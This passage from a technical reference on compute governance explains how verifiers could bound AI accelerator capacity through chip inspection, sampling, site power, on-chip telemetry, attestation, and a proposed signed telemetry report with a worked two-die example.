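For Blackwell, physical inspection sets a far tighter ceiling than memory traffic can. If an operator reported half of the package's real speed, the gap between the report and the ceiling would reveal the underreporting, or at least require an explanation.

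No physical law fixes the ratio of peak speed to transistor count. A verifier using the same method in 2020 would have started from the A100, which has 54.2 billion transistors and a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, and calculated a ceiling of about 460 trillion for a chip with 80 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its peak is more than twice that ceiling. NVIDIA had doubled the number of operations per block per cycle, added blocks and raised the clock speed.

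A more specialised design could fit more compute into the same number of transistors, because an H100 uses most of its transistors for things other than multiplying. Its full die has 144 blocks and can start about 295,000 FP16 multiply-accumulates per cycle, or one for roughly every 270,000 transistors. FP16 numbers carry 11 significant bits, and a textbook circuit that multiplies two of them needs 121 AND gates and about 110 one-bit adders. At 6 transistors per gate and 28 per adder, the circuit needs about 3,800 transistors.

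The comparison is a little unfair because a working unit also has to align and add floating-point numbers, and it needs registers, caches and wiring to supply its data. But if a complete unit took 20,000 transistors and a designer gave half of an 80-billion-transistor chip to such units, the chip would have 2 million of them. At the H100's clock speed, they could perform about 7,300 trillion operations per second, seven times the H100's peak.

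Such a chip might be a poor product, since most software couldn't keep it supplied with data. It would also draw about 5.6 kilowatts at the A100's lowest energy per FP16 operation. A designer can exceed the transistor ratio by adding arithmetic units, but the power ceiling still applies because all those units need current. A verifier should work out both ceilings and use the lower one.

Short number formats make the problem worse. The usual form of FP4 has only two significant bits, so its basic multiplier needs 4 AND gates, compared with 121 for FP16. Four FP4 operations add as much to TPP as one FP16 operation, but four FP4 multipliers need only 16 AND gates. A designer who leaves out the longer formats can therefore get a higher TPP from the same number of transistors.

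Google's TPU 8t suggests that real products already exceed the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors. Its peak of 12,600 trillion FP4 operations per second corresponds to a TPP of 50,400, all from one compute die. At the H100's ratio, that would take about 255 billion transistors, while a Blackwell die has 104 billion. A denser process probably explains part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

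The ratio is best used to test chips of a familiar design and generation. If an operator declares ordinary GPUs but the packages contain much more silicon than the declared model should, something is wrong. For an unfamiliar chip, the verifier needs to know how much of the die is matrix units, which requires seeing the design or looking inside the chip.

### Units that are switched off

Even a familiar die has more units than its datasheet lists. Including the 12 disabled blocks on the high-end H100 raises its capacity ceiling by 9%. For the version with 114 active blocks and a slower clock, the difference is 43%. At a site with 10,000 high-end H100s, the disabled blocks would add as much capacity as 909 accelerators if they all worked.

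Makers disable units on a die mainly because some are faulty. But a maker that wants to sell identical products also has to disable working units on its best dies. LEONARDO's custom A100s show that a maker can leave more of these units on when a customer wants it.

Whether the operator could turn the spare blocks back on depends on how the maker disabled them. A firmware setting is weak evidence that they will stay off, because new firmware could change it. Makers can also disable blocks by blowing tiny fuses on the die. This is irreversible, but the effect of a blown fuse depends on how the chip uses it. If the fuse directly cuts off a block's power or enable signal, no software can turn the block back on. If the chip's firmware reads the fuse to determine which blocks to start, modified firmware might start the disabled blocks anyway.

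A verifier would therefore want the maker's circuit diagrams to see what the fuses control, and would want a laboratory to examine a few chips to confirm that the diagrams match the silicon. The laboratory could also try to start the disabled blocks with its own firmware. If it failed, that would be useful evidence that the blocks can't be started, but not proof, since the maker may know a method that the laboratory doesn't.

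A laboratory could also check whether the spare blocks stay inactive by watching the chip while the rest of it is running. Most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, with the bare back of the silicon facing up, and silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that someone who removes the lid and thins the silicon can observe transistors switching. This would show that the blocks were off during the test, but not that they must stay off.

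If none of this evidence is available, the verifier can count every block. An uncertainty of 9% is small compared with the other ceilings, and accepting it may be easier than arguing about fuses.

### Infrared and X-ray images

A laboratory can take apart a few packages, as TechInsights did with a Blackwell. An operator with 10,000 expensive accelerators won't want inspectors to take many of them apart. Non-destructive imaging would let the verifier check more accelerators.

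*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes photographing a chip through its back with short-wave infrared light and a lightly modified digital camera. The method is for chips already installed in finished products and doesn't require unmounting or destroying them. Huang wants to rule out hidden malicious circuitry. A chip can test its own logic, but extra circuits could fake the result, so the image is used to check that there is no room for them. The same combination would suit a capacity check. A timed test would show the chip's minimum capacity, and the image would limit how much hardware the test could have left unused.

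Infrared light can't resolve individual transistors. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1.1 micrometres, and an ordinary lens can't separate details much smaller than half a wavelength. At the H100's density, a square half a wavelength wide holds about 30 transistors. Blocks are much easier to count. If the H100's 144 blocks filled the whole die, each would cover 5.7 mm². Caches and links take up some of the die, but the blocks should still be millimetres across. In principle, an image could therefore confirm the model of a die and the number of its blocks, including the disabled ones.

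Accelerators are hard to image, though. The inspector has to stop the machine, remove the cooler and refit it afterwards. The silicon may also need thinning for a clear image, and few operators would allow that on working hardware.

Stacked dies are a more basic obstacle to infrared imaging. Infrared light entering the back of a die reaches the transistors first and then the metal wiring, which is opaque. In the MI300X, the compute dies sit on top of the base dies, so the compute dies' wiring would hide most of the base dies. A maker could put extra matrix units in a base die, and an infrared image taken from above would not show them.

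A maker can also cover the top die deliberately. AMD has announced a family of chips, for uses such as defence systems, in which a second die full of sensors covers the entire back of the main one. TechRadar reports that the chip won't start if someone removes the protective die, and that samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD designed this to stop attackers, but it would presumably block an inspector's camera too. A chip that is hard to look into helps a verifier who relies on signed reports but hinders one who relies on images.

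X-rays pass through silicon and reveal metal well, so an X-ray image can show the solder joints, the outlines of stacks and whether a package contains an undeclared die. A flat image superimposes all the layers, and separating them requires many images from different angles. Inspectors also have to remove the cooler and other thick metal parts, which would otherwise obscure the rest.

Imaging a chip in finer detail takes far more time. A flat image of an 814 mm² die has 814 million pixels if each pixel is 1 micrometre wide, and about 2 trillion if each is 20 nanometres wide, which is roughly the resolution needed to trace the finest wiring. A machine that recorded a million pixels per second would take 14 minutes to make the coarser image and 24 days to make the finer one. Scanning every accelerator for its general layout is therefore conceivable, but checking circuits in detail is practical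 only for a handful of samples.

### Sampling the declared chips

A verifier who can bound one package still has to extend the result to a whole site. Inspecting a random sample is usually enough to catch widespread cheating. If 1% of the 10,000 entries in the operator's inventory are false, the chance that 300 random picks miss them all is about

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

so the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample hardly needs to grow with the site: 300 picks would do almost as well among 100,000 accelerators. It does grow quickly as the number of false entries shrinks:

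| False entries among 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 24 | about 1,170 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |

The third row matters for strict agreements. Suppose the operator has declared H200s as A100s. Each false entry understates the site's capacity by 677 trillion FP16 operations per second, so 24 of them hide slightly more than the capacity of 16 H100s, which is the most that the draft international agreement allows in an uncovered cluster. To catch a violation of that size, a verifier has to inspect more than a tenth of the site.

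These odds assume that an inspection always recognises a false entry. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one with 300 picks falls from 95% to 78%. A quick look at the label is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the die. But if removing the cooler, taking an image and refitting everything took two hours per accelerator, one team would need 75 eight-hour days to inspect 300.

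The operator must not be able to swap hardware once it knows which inventory entries the verifier has chosen, so inspectors can seal the racks before drawing the sample. They should also pick machines on the floor and look for them in the inventory, because sampling only from the list would never uncover a machine that the operator left off it.

### Making sure each chip counts once

An operator might move 2,000 declared accelerators to a secret site and then show inspectors some of the remaining ones twice. Inspectors could check serial numbers to catch this, but labels are easy to copy and the operator's software could report false numbers. A cryptographic identity inside the chip would be harder to copy, but it would help only if the verifier trusts it.

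A hardware fingerprint relies instead on small accidental differences between chips of the same model. The verifier records the fingerprint at the first inspection and checks it at later ones. Alpay and Alpay's timing map is one candidate, if the verifier can trust the driver. Inspectors could avoid relying on the driver by photographing random marks on the package or by attaching a tag with a random pattern of reflective particles. They would have to ensure that nobody moved the tag or replaced the die beneath it.

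At a large site, each chip's fingerprint must be extremely distinctive. Ten thousand accelerators make about 50 million pairs. If two different chips looked the same once in a million comparisons, even an honest operator's site would produce around 50 false matches. Keeping the chance of even one false match to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 5 billion. The fingerprint must also stay stable as the chip heats up and ages. If one chip in a thousand failed to match its own earlier record, every full inspection would wrongly flag about ten accelerators as substitutes.

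If inspectors check all the racks within a short period, the fingerprint matters less, because the operator has little time to move machines between rooms. With several sites, inspectors would have to arrive at all of them on the same day.

### Site power and satellite images

The electrical supply gives an independent limit on the number of accelerators a site can run. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for about 10,000 H100s is about 1 kilowatt each, including cooling and other equipment. If inspectors find that the transformers and generators can supply only 10 megawatts, the site can't run 20,000 H100s at full power.

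A site with only enough power to run 10,000 accelerators at full power could still contain 20,000. The operator could keep half of them off, or run 15,000 at two thirds of their normal power. The second option would probably deliver more computation than 10,000 at full power, because lower voltages reduce the energy per operation. Newer accelerators also do more work per watt, so a limit calculated for H100s would be too low for a site that had replaced them with newer models. Like the transistor ratio, the estimate depends on identifying the hardware correctly.

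Analysts can use satellite images of a site's cooling equipment and electrical substations to estimate its power, and then use the power to estimate the number of chips. Each step adds uncertainty. Harack and colleagues see such methods as a way to understand the broad shape of a state's activities, including its investment in computing and power. They also plan for the possibility that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, small sites would matter as much as large ones.

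US law already has a threshold well below what satellites can detect. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other listed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That is the capacity of 758 H200s, which would need less than 1 megawatt. The bureau adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Exporters depend on customer records to apply the limit. Holland & Knight explain that a data centre is presumed to be a prohibited destination if it can't or won't provide enough information about its customers.

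Inspecting declared chips cannot reveal chips kept elsewhere. A verifier could open every declared package, measure every die and match every fingerprint, and the operator could still have another 10,000 accelerators in an undeclared building.

To look for those, the verifier has to compare the declared total with the number that factories have made and sold. The January 2025 rule provides some of the data by requiring factories to send the US government quarterly reports on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers, including product names and quantities. Only a few factories can make such chips, which keeps the task manageable. But the reports don't cover approved designers, who include NVIDIA, AMD and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

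## How far can today's on-chip counters be trusted?

Inspectors who open every declared package learn what hardware a site has, but not how the operator runs it. The accelerators' on-chip counters record that. Operators already collect this telemetry to find faults and idle machines, so a verifier could ask for it without waiting for new hardware. Its value depends on how accurate the counters are and how easily an operator could falsify their readings.

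### What the chips report

NVIDIA provides two main sets of readings. The driver, the software through which a server controls its GPUs, supplies the basic ones through a library called NVML and a command-line tool called nvidia-smi. A separate tool, DCGM, reads hardware counters that follow individual parts of the chip. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, a reference page for programmers, and NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the manual for the DCGM counters, define the activity measures below:

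| Reading | What it measures | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use | the physical state of the chip or board | NVML |
| GPU utilisation | share of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU | NVML |
| Block activity | share of time in which a block of cores had work assigned, averaged over all blocks | DCGM |
| Tensor activity | share of cycles in which the tensor cores were active | DCGM |
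| Memory activity | share of cycles in which data moved to or from HBM | DCGM |
| Link traffic | bytes per second to the host and to other GPUs | DCGM |

AMD's management tools supply similar readings. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* describes a cluster telemetry system that collects data from both makers' drivers, every ten seconds by default. *CompPow* (2026) splits the MI300X's power reading among the compute dies, the I/O dies and HBM, which would help a verifier estimate computation from power.

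Each DCGM counter value is an average over at least 100 milliseconds. The hardware can't read some counters together, so DCGM switches between them and estimates the values it misses. DCGM also conflicts with NVIDIA's developer tools, and NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM while engineers use those tools. During a pause the log contains only blanks, so a gap in an operator's records may have a legitimate cause.

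### What "GPU utilisation" means

If a program occupied one of the H100's 132 blocks for a full second while the other 131 were idle, GPU utilisation would still be reported as 100%. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) notes that the figure doesn't show how well programs use the chip's resources, even though much scheduling software relies on it. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that utilisation also stays high while a chip waits for memory or for other processors. A language model generating one reply at a time could therefore show nearly 100% utilisation while achieving less than 1% of peak arithmetic.

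Block activity has a similar weakness, because blocks waiting for data count as active. Tensor activity is much closer to what a verifier wants. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines it with the clock speed to estimate the share of peak arithmetic achieved. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

share of peak ≈ tensor activity × (average clock ÷ clock used for the peak figure)

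The measures can diverge, as an example in NVIDIA's manual shows. A test program ran FP16 matrix arithmetic on an A100 at about 253 trillion operations per second, 81% of the rated 312 trillion, even though the GPU's engines were active 97% of the time and its tensor cores 93%. A clock speed of about 1,230 MHz instead of the full 1,410 MHz would explain the gap between 81% and 93%, but the example doesn't give the clock speed.

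The clock matters even more when a chip is idle for part of the time. Suppose an H100 runs at full load at 1,980 MHz for half a second, then idles at 345 MHz for another half second. It is active for 50% of the time but 85% of the cycles, because fewer cycles pass while it idles. Multiplying 85% by the chip's throughput at 1,980 MHz would therefore overstate the work done by 70%. Using the average clock, which is 59% of 1,980 MHz, corrects the error, since 59% of 85% is 50%.

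*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in newer NVML counters, which NVIDIA has supported since the H100's generation. The counters' block activity readings differed from those of Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's detailed profiler, by 28 percentage points on average before correction for the clock and by about 2 after it. The counters accumulate continuously, so they don't miss short bursts of work. However, users can't retrieve the raw counts, which a verifier would prefer to percentages.

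Tensor activity also doesn't distinguish between number formats. The same 93% reading represents twice as many operations in INT8 as in FP16. The newer NVML counters separate integer, half-precision and double-precision tensor work, but Wassermann and colleagues list no separate counter for FP8.

A trustworthy activity counter could help a verifier estimate a chip's maximum speed, whereas a timed test gives only a minimum. The test shows that the A100 in NVIDIA's example can perform at least 253 trillion operations per second. The counter shows that its tensor cores were active 93% of the time, so at that clock speed the chip could reach only about 272 trillion. If half the chip's speed were being held back, the counter would show far lower activity. To set an upper bound, the verifier would also need to know the highest possible clock speed and that the average covers every usable block.

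### How accurate the power sensor is

Higher-end NVIDIA GPUs measure power with a shunt resistor, a component with a known, very low resistance in the supply line. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across it, which is proportional to the current. NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5 watts. *Part-time Power Measurements*, a study of more than 70 GPUs, compared some of them with an external meter and found that the error was usually within ±5%, rather than ±5 watts. For an H100 drawing 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts. Each GPU's reading rose almost perfectly in line with true power, so calibrating each GPU would remove much of the error.

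The sensor's timing is harder to correct. An A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only 25 milliseconds, so the sensor misses three quarters of the running time. Readings for one short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. When the load rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, the errors in estimated energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions, so that the sensor measured different parts of the program, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

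The H100 offers an "instant" reading with the same 25-millisecond window and a default reading that averages over one second. On several other models, a 2023 driver release shortened the default averaging period from one second to 100 milliseconds, and later releases changed it back. A power log is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the driver version and which reading was logged.

A 5% error in a power sensor is large for ruling out hidden work, even though it is small for managing a data centre. If an A100 draws 400 watts and the sensor reads 5% low, the log omits 72 kilojoules per hour. At 0.51 picojoules per INT8 operation, that energy would be enough for hidden work equal to about 13% of the chip's hourly FP16 capacity. The tightest bound that Kimpson and colleagues derived from power was 5.9%.

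AMD's sensors have been studied less. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) claims to be among the first studies to compare on-chip and off-chip sensors on AMD's MI250X and MI300 systems. *CompPow* warns of errors as high as 80% in earlier methods and uses one that accounts for the averaging in AMD's power logger.

Readings also differ in what they cover. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module, the standard reading covers only the GPU and its HBM. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) found that the whole module used 12.5% more energy than that reading showed. The difference was larger for the GB10, a smaller chip with a CPU and a GPU, which used 39% less energy than a separate graphics card when the comparison covered only its GPU, but 3% more when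 it covered its whole package.

### Who controls a reading

All of these errors can occur at an honest site. A dishonest operator has several opportunities to change a reading before the verifier receives it:

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | components on the board turn a current into a number | the board's maker, though the operator has physical access |
| Firmware | software on the GPU's own control processors handles the reading | NVIDIA, which writes and signs it |
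| Driver | the server receives the reading | NVIDIA writes it, but the operator installs it and could modify it |
| Monitoring tool | a program requests and stores readings | the operator |
| Report | someone sends the log to the verifier | the operator |

The operator controls everything that handles the readings after the firmware, so it could report invented numbers even if the sensors are accurate. Signed firmware and attestation are attempts to make the readings trustworthy after they leave the chip.

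They depend on a hardware root of trust, which consists of unchangeable code and a secret key built into the silicon. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of its system, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100 from the driver's code, patents and intercepted messages. The main steps are:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it.
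2. When the GPU starts, the unchangeable code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece then checks the next before running it.
3. The GPU derives an attestation key by mixing its built-in secret with hashes of the firmware.
4. It uses this key to sign a report with 64 records. Each contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions.
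5. The verifier checks the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values.

NVIDIA supplies the key, the certificates and the list of acceptable firmware. An American regulator might accept this, but a rival government would have to trust an American company to judge American data centres.

### Confidential computing

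Attestation is part of confidential computing, which lets customers run private work on a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same protection for NVLink traffic between GPUs. The CPU signs a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, and the GPU signs its own report. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after checks on both succeed.

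Confidential computing protects the customer from the machine's owner. In a capacity check, the owner may also be the customer, and the verifier is the outsider. Gu and colleagues note that the protected virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. If the owner writes all the software inside the virtual machine, confidential computing can hide the owner's work from everyone, including the verifier. The verifier would need its own monitoring program inside the virtual machine, with the CPU's report as evidence that the program was there at launch.

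Confidential mode also hides more of the GPU from software on the server. When Gu and colleagues read 4.2 million register locations on an H100, about 8% returned non-zero values in normal mode, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did in confidential mode. No public documentation explains what most of those registers do.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its connections. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer, but a state checking another state's data centre can't ignore an adversary who owns the chips and has years to work on them. The software has weaknesses too. Gu and colleagues cite flaws in both AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines, and a compromised virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. They also found that some of the data organising the driver's commands to the GPU was unencrypted, and they reported their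 findings to NVIDIA.

### Genuine firmware and correct counters

If every certificate is valid and every hash matches, the verifier knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU started with firmware that NVIDIA released. That firmware can still produce wrong or incomplete readings. An H100 that passes attestation has the same 25-millisecond window in its instant power reading as any other H100. Its shunt resistor can also be off by 5%, and a firmware hash can't reveal a faulty or altered resistor.

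The signed report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, also contains no clock speeds, power readings or operation counts. The verifier gets these separately, through the driver and the operator's monitoring tools, so a genuine attestation report could accompany a forged activity log.

The counters can also be incomplete, because firmware reports only what its designers chose to count. If the approved firmware has no activity counter for a collective engine, its hashes will still match, so checking them won't reveal the omission. Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so a verifier can confirm which version is running but can't inspect how it calculates the values it reports.

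Attestation is more useful for establishing a chip's identity. The certificates could help inspectors count each GPU only once. One of them is for the GPU's model, so a verifier could use it to look up the rated speed, provided it distinguishes products that share a die, such as the two versions of the H100.

### Recognising training from telemetry

Even coarse readings contain information about what a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine basic NVML readings every second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and included training, inference and non-AI work such as scientific computing. They then trained a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, to decide whether a GPU was training a model.

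The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. When it was trained on eight GPU models and tested on ordinary workloads on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% in every case. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest examples of disguised training that weren't in its training data.

These readings take little computing time to collect. Rahman and Tajdari contrast them with WAVE, a monitoring proposal that uses Nsight Compute's detailed counters and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time. However, the classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training samples as training. At a site with 10,000 accelerators running only inference, it would flag about 300 each time it classified the whole site, so a verifier would have to look for repeated or coordinated alarms.

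*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) looks more closely at how power changes over time. Its verifier learned only from recordings of Llama language models training on a single GPU, then measured how closely other recordings resembled them. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama recordings. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, were further away. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary. The pattern therefore seems to carry over between similar models, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would hold in a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

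Both studies examine how GPUs are used. Neither method estimates the speed a GPU could reach, and a GPU running at half that speed can still look like one in training. Their results can put an upper bound on the number of training operations only when combined with a capacity figure. Suppose telemetry shows that a site's 10,000 H100s trained models for no more than six days. At the rated FP16 speed, they performed at most 5.1 × 10^24 operations, about half the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the chips were twice as fast as reported, the maximum would be just above the threshold, even if the classifier had made no mistakes.

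The classifiers also depend on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that their result holds only if the counters are trustworthy, which would require protected hardware and secure logging beyond what the operator's software can provide.

### The case for a public baseline

One proposal is for publicly funded computing centres to start publishing telemetry now, labelled with the work that produced it. Frontier developers have large clusters but little reason to reveal what each run was doing, while independent researchers can label their runs but have few GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used about 117 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 GPUs accumulates in 42 seconds.

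A public project that trains an open model can provide labelled telemetry at large scale. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, for example, has more than 10,000 GH200s, and researchers used it to train Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public. Sharing telemetry from such a project would reveal little that isn't already public. Centres elsewhere could add data from other hardware and workloads, and later install external meters beside the on-chip sensors.

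The data would help a verifier tell ordinary errors from tampering. If honest sensors are often off by 5%, a 3% difference between a GPU's reading and an external meter isn't suspicious, but a 15% difference needs an explanation. *Part-time Power Measurements* made that comparison on only about 20 GPUs. Data from thousands would show how sensors age, how often logs have gaps and how driver updates change the readings.

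Hardware telemetry could benefit operators too. In *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) collected about 150 kinds of readings from each server without looking at the customer's program. They identified five configuration problems on a cluster running a DeepSeek model, and fixing them made the job about 6% faster. Data collection took less than 1.5% of the CPU's time.

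The main objection to voluntary telemetry is that the operators who volunteer it are the ones nobody suspects. Their data would show what genuine telemetry looks like, but not whether a verifier could recognise a forgery. A forger could also study the same data, and a developer might cite its participation as proof of compliance and resist stronger checks. These are good reasons not to base an agreement on voluntary telemetry, but they don't make it less useful for calibration. Even a verifier with tamper-proof counters would need to know how much genuine readings vary.

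## What telemetry would make a capacity report trustworthy?

An H100's signed attestation report leaves out clock speeds, power readings and operation counts. A trustworthy capacity report would include those measurements in its signed part and cover every die in the package, so that an operator could not alter a reading or leave out a die without detection.

### A specification, field by field

No published standard seems to list what such a report should contain, so the specification below is this reference's own, based on the ways timed tests, inspections, meters and counters can go wrong. "Untrusted" means a reading exists but the operator could alter it. "Missing" means no public documentation describes the reading in a form a verifier could use.

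| Field | Contents | False report it would expose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die identity | a signed certificate from every die | a die left out, swapped or counted twice | one certificate per GPU exists; one per die is missing |
| Active units | which blocks are on, and which can never be turned on | a version with extra working blocks | block count untrusted; signed map missing |
| Partition state | the logical devices in the package, and the dies each one uses | an eighth of a package presented as a whole one | untrusted |
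| Clock and voltage | highest permitted clock, cycles run, voltage of each die | a fast chip slowed down for a test | clock untrusted; signed limit and voltages missing |
| Operations | a count for each number format and die, and the share of cycles in which the matrix units were busy | FP8 work declared as FP16; units faster than declared | activity untrusted; signed counts missing |
| Memory and die-to-die traffic | bytes sent and received, counted at both ends | a working die left out | HBM activity untrusted; die-to-die counts missing |
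| Collective engine | bytes handled and additions performed | a processor disguised as a collective engine | missing |
| Energy | total for the period | more hidden work than the energy allows | outside meters exist; on-chip sensors untrusted |
| Time | start, end and powered-on time | hours cut from the record | verifier's clock exists; log times untrusted; protected counter missing |

A verifier can calculate capacity from die identity, active units, partition state and the clock limit if they also know how many operations each block performs per cycle. The design determines that number, so a verifier who distrusts the maker has to establish it independently. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones for an approximate answer. A laboratory could get a precise answer by stripping a sample chip layer by layer, scanning it and working out the operations per cycle from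 its circuits.

The other fields record use, but a verifier can also use them to check whether the capacity figure is plausible. Some of the necessary counters may already be on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and cites a RAND analysis that lists counters for floating-point operations and instructions on the H100. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the cheapest basis for metering computation but also the weakest against a dishonest operator.

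### Protecting the record

Each die needs its own secret key. If the package had only one key, the die holding it would also have to sign the other die's readings, and an operator who tampered with the connection between them could supply false readings. With a key in every die, the verifier expects one signature from each and can compare the signatures with the maker's record of which dies went into which package.

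Baker and colleagues describe a similar check for whole clusters, where an operator might mix in accelerators that don't keep records. Each compliant chip would check that its neighbours have a certificate signed by the verifier before working with them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that encrypted links between accelerators could help prove which ones belong to a cluster. The same methods could work between dies within a package.

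A dishonest maker could keep copies of the keys or sign firmware that reports false counts. The parties would therefore need a secure way to generate keys and to revoke the maker's authority to approve firmware. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that authority to the verifier.

The counters should only go up and should keep their values when the power goes off. They also have to be large enough not to overflow and start again from zero. A 64-bit counter of clock cycles on a 2 GHz die would take 292 years to overflow. A 64-bit counter of individual operations, on a die that performs 786 trillion per second, would overflow in about six and a half hours. An 80-bit counter of the same operations would last 49 years.

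Baker and colleagues propose another useful counter, which would go up with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without the approved firmware. If the count is the same at two inspections, the operator didn't swap the firmware in between.

To protect the log, each entry can include a hash of the one before it. If an operator deleted entry 57, the hash in entry 58 would not match entry 56. An operator could still delete the newest entries undetected, because no remaining entry would contain their hashes. The chip therefore also has to store the number of entries it has written and include that number in its signed report.

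An operator could still replay last month's report, whose signatures would remain valid. To prevent this, the verifier sends an unpredictable number, or nonce, with every request. Each die signs the nonce together with its current counter values and the hash of its latest log entry, so an old report fails the check.

Gaps in the log need an explanation too. The accelerator may have been off, or the operator may have switched off the monitoring and kept using the accelerator. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the chip a password at start-up and storing it only in memory that is erased when the chip loses power. An external electricity meter is a simpler check, because an accelerator that draws 500 watts throughout a gap was not off.

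Tamper detection also has to cover the hardware. An operator might cut a sensor's wire or replace the resistor it uses to measure current. Seals and cameras can provide evidence of such tampering, as long as inspectors check a random sample of machines.

These protections preserve the counter's value even if it is wrong. A verifier could test the counter by having the chip multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, which should raise the FP16 count by about 1.1 trillion. But a maker could design a counter that counts correctly only during tests, so Baker and colleagues want verifiers to check the design for hidden functions, then confirm that sampled chips match it.

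### A worked report

Consider a hypothetical package with two compute dies, A and B, and an I/O die that contains a collective engine. Each compute die has 100 blocks, of which 96 are active, and each block performs 4,096 FP16 operations or 8,192 FP8 operations per cycle. The package appears to software as one device. Its report covers one hour:

| Field | Die A | Die B |
|---|---|---|
| Active blocks | 96 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
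| Highest permitted clock | 2.0 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| Average clock | 1.8 GHz | 1.8 GHz |
| FP16 operations | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| FP8 operations | 0.4 × 10^18 | 0.4 × 10^18 |
| Matrix units busy | 55% of cycles | 55% of cycles |
| HBM traffic | 9,000 TB | 9,000 TB |
| Sent to the other compute die | 2,000 TB | 1,500 TB |
| Received from the other compute die | 1,500 TB | 2,000 TB |

The I/O die reports that it received 720 TB over the network and passed 360 TB of this to the compute dies. Its collective engine performed 1.8 × 10^14 additions. The verifier's own meter recorded 1,750 kilojoules for the whole package.

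Capacity follows from the active blocks and the highest clock:

96 × 4,096 × 2.0 × 10^9 ≈ 786 × 10^12 FP16 operations per second for each die

The package total is 1,573 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 25,170. That exceeds the 21,000 limit in the January 2026 export rule, but one die alone would score about 12,580, so an exporter would have a reason to leave out a die.

The next check is whether the dies had time to do the reported operations. At the average clock of 1.8 GHz, each die could perform 2.55 × 10^18 FP16 operations in an hour, or twice as many in FP8. The share of the hour that the reported work needs is

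1.2 / 2.55 + 0.4 / 5.10 ≈ 55%

A result above 100% would prove that some of the figures were false. A result of 55% is possible, but it doesn't rule out faster hardware. If each block secretly performed twice as many operations per cycle, the same work would take only about 27% of the hour. The busy-cycle counter would reveal this by showing about 27% instead of 55%.

For the energy check, assume that tests on trusted packages of the same model gave these ranges:

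- 0.35 to 0.45 picojoules per FP16 operation
- 0.18 to 0.22 picojoules per FP8 operation
- 150 to 200 watts of overhead

The reported work should then have used between 1,524 and 1,976 kilojoules. The meter read 1,750 kilojoules, so the report passes. However, if the reported work and the overhead were both at the bottom of their ranges, 226 kilojoules would be left over. That is enough for 1.26 × 10^18 hidden FP8 operations at 0.18 picojoules each, or 39% of the number reported.

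If the operator removes die B and its work from the report, the remaining work still needs 55% of die A's time, so the report passes the time check. It fails the energy check because one die's work plus the overhead accounts for at most 1,348 kilojoules, 402 less than the meter recorded. Die A's traffic count also shows 2,000 TB going to a die that isn't in the report.

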